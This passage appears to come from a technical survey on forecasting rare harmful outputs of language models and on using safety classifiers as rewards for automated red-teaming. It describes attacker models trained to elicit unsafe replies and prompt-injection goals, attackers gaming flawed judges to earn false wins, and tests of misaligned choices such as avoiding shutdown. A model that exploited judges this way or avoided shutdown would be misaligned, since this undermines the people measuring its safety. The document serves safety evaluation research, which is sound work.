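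One approach they tested was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) the altered one, each hit counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. A hit that is 1,000 times as common under q therefore counts as only a thousandth of a hit. The model's score for the target token guides the choice of q but doesn't determine what counts as a hit. A poor guide makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, a protection that an ordinary search lacks.

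The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolates to the rare event. Importance sampling generally did better, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a single run. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. One of the extrapolation methods tends to overestimate instead. It did best when they penalised underestimates heavily, which is sensible if a developer might read a zero as proof of safety.

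### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, try to predict from the small set how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be. Their basic quantity is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast has five steps:

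1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries score at least that high. For the highest of 1,000 the share is 1/1,000, and for the tenth highest it is 1/100.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
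5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random draws tends toward one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at the high end. They base this choice on an analogy with how language models improve during training, so the real evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

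In practice, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here is an invented example that, for simplicity, uses only two of the ten points:

| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability | −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.00001 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.001 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.016 | 1.8 |
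| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.083 | 1.08 |

Each value in the last column is 0.6 times the one before it. No test query produced the behaviour more than once in 1,000 replies, but the worst of 100,000 queries should produce it about once in 12 replies.

A developer may also want the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when each query gets one reply. For queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

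aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each, they wrote one sentence containing harmful information and had a language model generate 100,000 queries that might elicit it. They removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, so that a model could not simply repeat it from the query. They then computed the probability that each of two Claude models and the corresponding base models would output the sentence in response to each query. Finally, they tested whether they could use sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

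On average, the forecast missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4. The forecast's average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with test sets of 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The paper also reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

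The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line-fitting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler method 72% of the time. When forecasting aggregate risk across as many as 500,000 queries from 1,000 queries, the line-fitting method missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude and the simpler method by 2.5.

A second test used multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. The chosen output was that answer, so its probability is the chance of the behaviour being tested. Across 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the forecast of the answer's probability under the worst prompt was off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18 when no prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above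 0.5, which is when a forecast matters most. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

They also used the forecasts to plan a search. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and had to predict which would find the query with the highest elicitation probability. The forecast chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Where the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. This test compares whole searches, so it is closer to run-level evidence than most tests of a signal. But it still measured only the probability of the fixed sentence, so it shows that early scores predict later scores and provides little evidence about other harmful replies.

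### From one sentence to any harmful reply

Jones and colleagues call the probability of their fixed sentence a proxy, because a model can give the same information in many other words. A model might reveal a cake recipe with "use 200 grams of cocoa" or "you'll need 200 grams of cocoa", and a score based on the first sentence misses the second. The score is still a lower bound on the true risk, but it may be far below it. It can also rank queries wrongly if one query makes the chosen wording more likely and another makes a paraphrase more likely.

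To check this, they ran a smaller test that counted any reply containing the key word. They sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts missed by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The comparison with the main test is less favorable than it looks, because with at most 500 samples the smallest nonzero probability they could measure was 0.2%, which left much less room for very large errors. The key word is also a proxy, since a reply may mention a substance only to warn against it.

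*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives any reply that a judge labels harmful. It uses importance sampling, but alters the model instead of the inputs. The method draws replies from a copy of the target model that refuses less often, then weights each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

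This works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods reproduce a model's own rare replies. They collected a billion replies from a small model and labelled them for simple features such as profanity, to get genuine examples for comparison. No method reproduced the rare replies faithfully with little computation. On one profanity task, a model altered through its internal activations produced the required word surrounded by nonsense that the original would almost never write. Training on genuine examples gave much more realistic replies, but finding enough examples took millions of model calls.

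Yang and colleagues do not need genuine examples. They train the altered model with a graded signal and use a separate yes-or-no test to decide whether the event has occurred. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The events were simple ones that a program can check exactly, such as the appearance of a particular token.

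Measuring harm in general requires a judge, and when harm is rare the judge must make very few false-positive errors. With the error rates of Timm and colleagues' judge, a true rate of one harmful reply in 10,000 would be estimated at about 230 times its real value. The false-positive rate has to be well below one in 10,000 for such an estimate to mean much. To show with 95% confidence that it is even below one in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless replies and find no false positives.

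Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has also moved from fixed texts to written criteria. In 2025, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it proposed the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion stated in ordinary language. In the lab's later catalogue of unexpected behaviours, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), the first judge for self-harm used a criterion so loose that it counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. Over several rounds, people labelled what the searches had found, and a language model revised the criteria to match their labels. The team then sampled many more replies to each kind of prompt to estimate how often the behaviour occurred.

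### What a forecast still assumes

Even with a perfect judge, a forecast applies only to queries like those in the test set. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. They could still predict the worst risk among unseen rewordings, but the test set and the unseen set were a random 30% and 70% split of the same collection. Attackers and automated searches adapt their queries to the model, so a forecast based on ordinary queries puts no upper limit on the risk a search might find.

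The line also has to stay straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested it on sets up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set and expect it to extend further, but checking a forecast for a billion queries would take too much compute. Small differences among the top ten queries can change a forecast that far out by a large amount. In the invented example, the forecast for the worst of a billion queries is 72%. If the tenth-highest query had a probability of 0.00018 instead of 0.00001, and the highest stayed the same, the line would rise more slowly and the forecast would be 16%.

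## Classifier scores as the search reward

A safety classifier estimates how likely the target model's reply is to be harmful, and a search can use that estimate as its reward, the number it tries to raise. Unlike output probability, which depends on a text the tester picks in advance, a classifier can score whatever the target model writes. The classifier has learned from examples of harmful and harmless text, so its score should follow harm more closely than a phrase list or a word count does. But it makes mistakes, and a search may raise the score by finding those mistakes instead of harmful replies.

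### From two answers to a probability

Many safety classifiers are language models trained to answer a fixed question with one word, such as whether a reply carries out a harmful request. Before writing that word, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more likely token. Testers keep only the logits for the two possible answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, writes the score as

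p(harm) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit z, so this is the same as

p(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(Yes) − z(No))))

The classifier's score depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

A score that ignores the rest of the vocabulary can be high even when the model was unlikely to answer "Yes" or "No" at all. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.008 and "No" has 0.002, the score is 0.8, although the model was 99% likely to write something else. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reduces the problem by adding up the probabilities of variants of each answer, such as "yes" and "Yes". *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) also records the total probability of the two answers.

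A classifier's score measures its confidence that a reply is harmful, not how severe the harm is. A mild insult might score 0.99 because it is plainly an insult, while dangerous technical advice might score 0.6 because it resembles ordinary chemistry. A search that maximises the score will favour replies that are easy to recognise as harmful, which aren't always the most harmful ones.

Even as a measure of confidence, the score is often wrong. If a classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the replies that it scores at 0.9 are harmful. To measure calibration, researchers sort verdicts into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

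expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over all groups b

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open classifiers on model replies. The average error ranged from 11 percentage points for the best classifier to 28 for one version of the HarmBench classifier. That version's error was 15 points on one dataset and 53 on another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports similar average errors for newer classifiers, about 13 points for Llama Guard 4 and 26 for a small version of Granite Guardian.

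Poor calibration matters little if the search only ranks candidates. Dividing both logits by the same number, a common correction, moves overconfident scores toward 0.5 without changing their order, so a search that keeps its ten best inputs would keep the same ten. Calibration matters more when the search uses the size of the score, because a graded reward is almost binary if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1.

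The score may also depend on the request. When Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced every reply with a single space, Llama Guard 3 still gave the blank replies an average probability of being unsafe of 84% for unsafe requests and 37% for safe ones. If a classifier's score depends on the attacker's wording, a search could raise its reward by making the requests sound worse, without eliciting more harmful replies from the target model.

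### Why a graded score helps

Many recent systems train the attacker by comparing several attacks on the same goal. In the search that Liu and colleagues built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each goal. Training favours the attacks that beat their group's average. Here are three invented groups:

| Rewards of the 12 attacks | Group average | Best attack's lead over the average |
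|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdicts, all failures: twelve 0s | 0 | 0 |
| Graded scores, all failures: ten 0s and two 0.2s | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| One false win: eleven 0s and one 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The attacker learns nothing from the first group, as usually happens with a yes/no reward when successes are rare. In the second group, the graded score favours the two attacks that got a partial answer. In the third group, a scoring error gives the false win a far larger lead than the two attacks that made real progress. Liu and colleagues then divide these leads by the spread of rewards within the group, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

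A yes/no reward can work if successes are common. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, reduced a small classifier's score to yes or no and still trained an effective attacker. The target model was small, and about 60% of the attacker's early conversations earned a below-average reward. Most groups of conversations therefore probably contained both successes and failures for the attacker to learn from.

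Graded scores may also make a judge's mistakes harder to exploit, although the evidence comes from training a model to be safer, not from training an attacker. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a commercial "decision-only" judge that returns the probability of a fixed label instead of writing text. The amount of output that Jev confidently passed as safe but the main reference classifier judged harmful fell in all 11 runs that used this probability as the reward, and rose in both runs that reduced it to yes or no.

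### Rewards written for each goal

A general safety classifier can only estimate whether a text is unsafe, not whether an attack achieved its particular goal. This makes it nearly useless for prompt injection, where the planted instruction may be to tell the user that they have won a car. A model that follows this instruction has failed, even though the text it produces isn't unsafe.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write thousands of goals, each with its own success criterion. A second model answered a yes/no question about each reply, such as whether it mentioned winning a car, and the probability of "yes" was the reward.

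They also trained attackers to get unsafe content from GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models. Here they averaged the goal's score with the score from OpenAI's Moderation classifier:

success reward = 0.5 × goal score + 0.5 × Moderation score

The full reward also included terms that favoured short and varied attacks. For comparison, they trained one attacker on the Moderation score alone (with a penalty for length) and another on Moderation plus a bonus for novelty. They tested every attacker on 654 goals kept out of training and counted an attack as successful if the reply's Moderation score was above 0.5. They then counted successes again by each goal's own criterion:

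| What the attacker earned reward for | Success by Moderation | Success by the goal's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation alone | 96% | 0% |
| Moderation and novelty | 69% | 1% |
| Moderation and the goal, one attack at a time | 89% | 15% |
| Moderation and the goal, varied series of attacks | 79% to 86% | 3% |

These are shares of attacks, averaged over three trained versions of each attacker. The first attacker could score zero and still get unsafe replies. It earned nothing for pursuing its assigned goal, so it probably found a kind of unsafe reply that was easy to get and kept getting it. Such a reply, like the phone number given in place of a cake recipe, is bad but isn't what the attack was meant to get.

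Beutel and colleagues observed that the attackers mostly pursued the Moderation score and largely ignored the goal, even when the reward included it. Averaging the two scores allows this, because a reply with a Moderation score of 0.95 and a goal score of 0.02 still receives 0.485, about half of the maximum. Multiplying them would reduce the reward to 0.019, but most early attempts would then get almost nothing, which is also the main weakness of a yes/no reward.

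### When the reward is also the grader

The attacker trained on Moderation alone was also evaluated with that score. Its 96% success rate still shows that the training worked. An untrained attacker succeeded only 1% of the time, so the trained one had learned to get replies that the classifier flags. A low rate would also have been informative, because a search that can't raise even the score it was trained on probably isn't finding much of what that score detects.

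But the 96% doesn't show why the score rose. The attacker may have found a weakness in GPT-4 Turbo or in the classifier, and either would produce the same figure. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report anecdotal evidence that narrower questions about specific goals seemed to reduce it.

Shared scoring also makes it hard to compare methods. The attacker trained on Moderation alone ranked first on Moderation and last on the goal's criterion. Readers who saw only the Moderation scores might have concluded that the per-goal rewards made red-teaming worse, when the other attackers were trained to optimize those rewards as well as Moderation.

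The attacks were also nearly identical. On a measure where 0 means no variety, that attacker scored 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the untrained one. Thousands of near-copies of one attack are closer to one observation than to thousands, so if the classifier misjudges the kind of reply this attack produces, almost all of the 96% is false. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) attributes such narrowing to rewards that count only success. Attacks close to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks close to earlier failures, so training kept moving toward the earlier successes, and it will do the same when the classifier has wrongly counted an attack as a success.

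Testing on new goals doesn't remove the problem if the same grader scores them. In the prompt-injection experiment, training raised success on unseen goals from 2% to between 32% and 42%, but the grader's yes/no questions determined both the training reward and the reported success rate. These figures are more convincing than the 96% because many of the criteria were easy to check, such as whether a reply contained a given phrase or link.

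In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) first rewarded an attacker using a ready-made malware detector that checked only whether a reply contained computer code. The attacker learned to exploit this by asking for an unspecified script, and the detector counted any code in the reply as malware, even if it was harmless. Measuring the success rate with the same detector would have made this look like progress.

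The team then trained a new attacker on 15 goals, using a language-model judge with a written checklist for each, and kept the detectors for a final test on six other goals. On the training goals, success rose from 34% to 85%, as graded by a larger language model using the same checklists. On the new goals, the detectors measured a rise from 21% to 29%. The second gain is much smaller, but the two tests used different goals and graders, so it is unclear how much of the first gain came from errors that both language-model judges made. The detectors were also unreliable. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the malware replies that the detector had marked as failures, they found many containing code it had missed.

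Guo and colleagues also separated the reward from the grader. They trained on a small classifier's verdicts, then had GPT-4o grade the final replies and counted only its highest harmfulness rating as a success. Three team members rated 132 replies themselves and agreed substantially with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). A separate grader catches false successes that fool only the reward classifier, but misses those that fool both.

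### How accurate the scores are

More accurate classifiers should make better rewards, and *There are Levels to It* (2025) found that attackers trained with stronger classifiers tended to perform better. Gao measured the accuracy of four judges on 596 replies that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their own classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to answer yes or no.

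The counts and success rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall. Human labelers judged 270 of the replies harmful, a success rate of 45%.

| Judge | Harmful replies flagged (of 270) | Harmless replies flagged (of 326) | Precision | Recall | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
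| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same replies give a success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The classifier catches nearly all the harmful replies but also flags about one in six harmless ones. The prompted judges miss between a third and nearly all of the harmful replies. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, and all three models are small, so these results are weak evidence about stronger judges. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes/no answer had a recall of 81%.

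In that earlier comparison, the HarmBench classifier had a recall of only 56%, compared with 97% here, but it flagged just 6 of 992 harmless replies (0.6%), compared with 16% here. The human labelers used different criteria, and most of the harmless replies that Wan and colleagues collected were easy to classify, while Gao's came from many models and attacks. HarmBench's developers also used Gao's set to validate the classifier, which may make it look better than it is. A judge's error rates on one set of replies are therefore a poor guide to its error rates on another.

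This affects how testers should correct a success rate. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. On the 596 replies that works well for the HarmBench classifier, since 53% × 0.835 is 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision falls when harm is rare. Suppose that only 5% of replies are harmful and the classifier's error rates stay the same:

measured rate = 0.974 × 5% + 0.16 × 95% = 20%

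Multiplying the 20% by 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, which subtracts the false-positive rate first, gives (20% − 16%) / (97.4% − 16%), or about 5%. This correction requires a false-positive rate measured on the same kind of replies. Using the 0.6% rate from the other comparison would give about 20%.

Used as a search reward, the classifier would give the search plenty of successes to learn from, but some would be false. A judge that misses 94% of harmful replies would provide almost nothing to learn from if the search used only its yes/no verdicts. Its graded scores might still be useful. If harmful replies typically score 0.3 and harmless ones 0.01, a cut-off of 0.5 labels both harmless, but the scores still rank the harmful replies higher.

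The AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a random harmful reply scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Gao doesn't report the AUC, so the low recall figures are better evidence against using these judges to report results than against using them to guide a search.

Gao also tried to turn correct "harmful" verdicts into "harmless" ones. The HarmBench classifier resisted surface rewording, but direct optimisation against its weights succeeded in 21 of 30 cases. Someone can therefore move the score a long way without changing how harmful the reply is. The experiment doesn't show how often a red-teaming search would produce false wins, because those are the opposite error (harmless replies with high scores) and a search can change replies only through the target model.

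### The bank's search

The Commonwealth Bank team faced these problems in a working system. In each round of the search, one model writes four goals with success criteria, and the attacker writes its 12 attacks on each. The chatbot or safeguard under test responds, and a scorer rates the response from 0 (it broke the policy) to 1 (it complied). The reward is

reward = 1 − compliance score

and a compliance score below 0.25 counts as a success, which the team calls a break. The program then removes near-duplicate attacks and failed measurements, adjusts the attacker, and starts the next round. The reported runs lasted 50 rounds.

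The scorer depends on the goal. If an attack tries to extract hidden instructions, a program can compare the reply with the real text, so the search doesn't need a judge. For questions about policy, the scorer is a language model. Liu and colleagues want every reward to meet three requirements:

- Informativeness: the reward separates stronger attacks from weaker ones.
- Reward validity: the reward reflects a real failure of the safeguard, not a fault in the testing.
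- Goal integrity: the attack achieved the goal for which it earned the reward.

The graded compliance score is informative because it gives partial credit for partial answers, but it can still give that credit for the wrong thing.

One of the bank's tasks shows how validity can fail. The attacker has to include a given piece of personal data in a text, and it earns a reward if a detector misses the data. If the attacker leaves the data out, the detector finds nothing, which looks like a success. The search therefore gives a reward only if the data is present. A simple text match can't check this reliably, because it rejects data that the attacker has disguised but a person could still read.

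The team compared several checkers on 800 generated attacks. An older language-model checker marked the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was absent, compared with 3.0% for Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for Jev. Jev was therefore at least as accurate as Opus on this measure, and its median time per check was 0.18 seconds, a twentieth of Opus's.

### The false wins

In 274 cases, Opus 4.8 credited an attack that had missed its objective, which is a failure of goal integrity. The bank's scorers for specific policies already try to prevent this by giving the judge the objective and its success criterion, and by rejecting a break if the judge attributes it to an unrelated failure. But the rejection rule works only if the judge identifies the failure as unrelated.

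The team then ran Jev on the same cases. Jev takes the policy, the attack and the reply, and estimates whether the reply breaches the policy. It rejected 223 of the 274 false wins (81%) and accepted the other 51 as wins.

Jev rejected 81% of the confirmed false wins, but strictness alone could produce a high rate, since a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. Jev is stricter than Opus. In a general sample of logged replies, it rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited. Its rejection rate on the confirmed false wins is much higher than that, so strictness alone doesn't explain the result, and Jev seems to distinguish the intended breach from other misbehaviour.

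It would also reject many real successes. Suppose that Opus credits 1,000 breaks and 100 of them are false, a share invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. If Jev's two rejection rates hold, the result is:

| | Real successes | False wins |
|---|---|---|
| Credited by Opus | 900 | 100 |
| Also credited by Jev | 646 | 19 |
| Rejected by Jev | 254 | 81 |

The share of false successes falls from 10% to about 3%, but the search loses 28% of its real successes. For a final report, people could read the 335 rejected cases. For training, losing those successes may be acceptable unless Jev consistently misses one kind. Using Jev's probability instead of its yes/no verdict might also recover some of them.

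Jev might also reject a smaller share of false wins outside the 274 cases. Those cases were found because Opus's written reasons contained hints of the error, and false wins with more convincing reasons may be harder to reject. The cases also had only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often two people would agree about them.

### Training a small judge on a larger judge's labels

The bank also tested Laya, a small open classifier with 421 million parameters that runs on the bank's own machines. Before any training on this task, Laya was close to guessing. The team trained it on 48,538 replies that Opus had labelled and tested it on 6,038 others:

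| Model | AUC | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya before training | 0.596 | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Laya after training | 0.971 | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Jev | 0.974 | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |

Precision, recall and AUC in this table are all calculated by taking Opus's verdicts as the truth. Laya and Jev were also tested on different mixes of replies. The published figures imply that Opus labelled about 21% of Laya's test replies as breaks and about 57% of Jev's. Precision and agreement both depend on that share, so they can't show which model is better. AUC is less sensitive to it, and the two models have about the same AUC.

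The rise from 0.596 to 0.971 shows that a small model can learn to imitate a large one on this task, but not that Laya recognises real breaks. Suppose Opus labels 1,000 replies, credits 100 of them as breaks, and is wrong about 20 of those 100. A model that copies every label agrees with Opus 100% of the time and has an AUC of 1, but it also credits the 20 false breaks. A model that corrects those 20 errors and changes nothing else is more accurate, but it agrees with Opus only 98% of the time.

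In the known false wins, Opus credits misbehaviour of the wrong kind. Laya is trained to predict Opus's labels, so it is likely to learn the same error. If Opus mislabelled replies at random, Laya might average out the mistakes and become more accurate than Opus, but these mistakes follow a pattern that Laya can learn. Laya may also be less able to avoid the error because it receives only the target's category, the attack and the reply, without the policy itself. The bank did not report how many of the 274 false wins Laya rejects, which would have been the most direct test.

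Even as a measure of imitation, 0.971 may be too high. The team kept the test attacks out of training but included other attacks from the same runs. Attacks from the same run are often similar, so Laya was probably trained on attacks much like many of the test cases. An attacker trained from scratch would produce replies less like the training data, and Gao cites earlier work in which judges became less accurate when the attack or the target model changed.

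Liu and colleagues did not test a replacement scorer during the search. Jev and Laya scored logged replies from attackers trained with other scorers, so the logs contain the kinds of mistakes those scorers rewarded. If Jev supplied the reward, the attacker would no longer earn a reward for the 223 false wins that Jev rejects. It would still earn one for replies like the 51 that Jev accepts, and training would make those more common. It might also find errors in Jev's scoring that never appeared in the logs because the earlier scorers did not reward them.

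## Repeated sampling against an automated judge

A search can exploit a judge's mistakes without any training, just by sampling replies until the judge flags one. If harmful replies are rare, most of the flagged replies will be harmless, even with a very accurate judge.

### One harmful reply in 10,000

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a target model's replies to a request is harmful. The judge has a recall of 0.9 and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a lower error rate than any judge had in the comparisons by Wan and colleagues or by Gao. In 10,000 tries, a tester should expect roughly this:

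| | Replies | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 10.9 |

Each try has a 0.109% chance of a flag, of which 0.009 percentage points come from real harm. Three results follow:

- Chance of at least one flag: 1 − (1 − 0.00109)^10,000, or more than 99.99%
- Chance that the first flag is real: 0.00009 / 0.00109, or about 8%
- Chance that the judge flags at least one harmful reply: 1 − (1 − 0.00009)^10,000, or about 59%

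A search that stops at the first flag will run for about 900 tries on average, and the success it reports will be false 11 times out of 12. If the search uses all 10,000 tries and people read every reply the judge flagged, they have a 59% chance of finding a real failure. At a minute per reply, that takes about 11 minutes, compared with 167 hours for reading all 10,000. The judge is therefore very good for selecting which replies people read, but far too unreliable to confirm a failure on its own.

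These figures assume that every reply has the same chance of being harmful and that the judge's errors are independent across replies, but real errors cluster. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies to one request in ten and never makes this mistake on the other nine. Its average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but the first flag is now correct for about 84% of the requests that get one. The result will be worse than in the example if the search finds inputs that reliably cause the judge to make errors.

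### Why more tries don't make a flag more reliable

The share of flags that are real doesn't depend on the number of tries. If p is the share of harmful replies, T the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this upper limit on what repeated sampling can achieve with an imperfect checker. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for automatically checked answers to maths problems, where the risk that an accepted answer is wrong depends on the model's ability and the checker's error rate.

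Precision does depend on how often the target model fails, and that varies between requests. Here is the judge from the example on four requests:

| Harmful share of replies | Average tries until the first flag | Chance that the first flag is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 527 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 918 | 8% |
| None | 1,000 | 0% |

After 10,000 tries, the judge will almost certainly have flagged at least one reply to each of the four requests. The attack success rate, counted by request, will be 100%, even though the model never gives a harmful reply to one of them. The number of tries before the first flag is weak evidence of whether a request ever gets a harmful reply, since a request that gets one in 10,000 tries takes nearly as long to be flagged as a request that never does.

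*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measures a similar problem in programming. Language models wrote programs until one passed a small set of tests, and the passing programs were then checked against a much larger set. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and passing programs for those tasks were more often wrong. When accepting a wrong program did at least as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used, and could be zero for weak models.

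That limit doesn't apply directly to red-teaming, where a false flag may waste only a minute of someone's time. It is more relevant to a search that reports the judge's verdicts without human review.

Asking the judge again helps if its errors are independent from one call to the next. Suppose that in the example the judge has an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each harmless reply every time it is asked. Taking the majority of three verdicts then raises precision from 8% to about 97%. But if the judge flags the same 0.1% of harmless replies every time, repetition removes none of those false flags. Repetition can even lower precision when the judge is wrong more often than not on particular replies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct and the checker accepts most of the wrong ones three times out of four. With enough votes, the majority accepts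 those wrong answers almost every time, and precision falls from 56% to 50%.

### Over-optimisation

Sampling more replies does not change how reliable each flag from a yes/no judge is, but it can make the selected reply worse when the judge gives a graded score. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the selected reply's score keeps rising, but its true value may rise at first and then fall.

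Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. They needed far more labels than people could provide, so a large reward model took the place of human judgment. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models as proxies, selected replies with the proxies, and scored the selected replies with the large model. To measure the strength of selection they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected replies depart from the model's ordinary ones:

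KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the gain in true value followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here α measures how much selection helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and disappears at d = α / β. In this invented example, α is 1 and β is 0.3:

| Replies drawn (n) | KL | d | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
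| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten draws. Beyond about 43, extra draws make the selected reply worse, and by 60,000 most of the gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions against new results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and allowed more selection before replies got worse.

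Random error in the score can't explain the decline by itself. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a higher score means a higher true value on average. The true value rises less than the score, but more selection never lowers it on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length.

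Training the proxy on more labels improves the results of selection, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 replies per prompt. It varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, used to train the proxy, and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly as √(log M). At that rate, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The paper's theory also implies that the useful amount of selection, measured by KL, grows with log M. A harm classifier trained on a few thousand labels may therefore stop being a useful guide early in a large search. Both studies measured the general quality of replies and used a model in place of people, so their exact curves may not apply to judgments of harm.

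### When the decline appears

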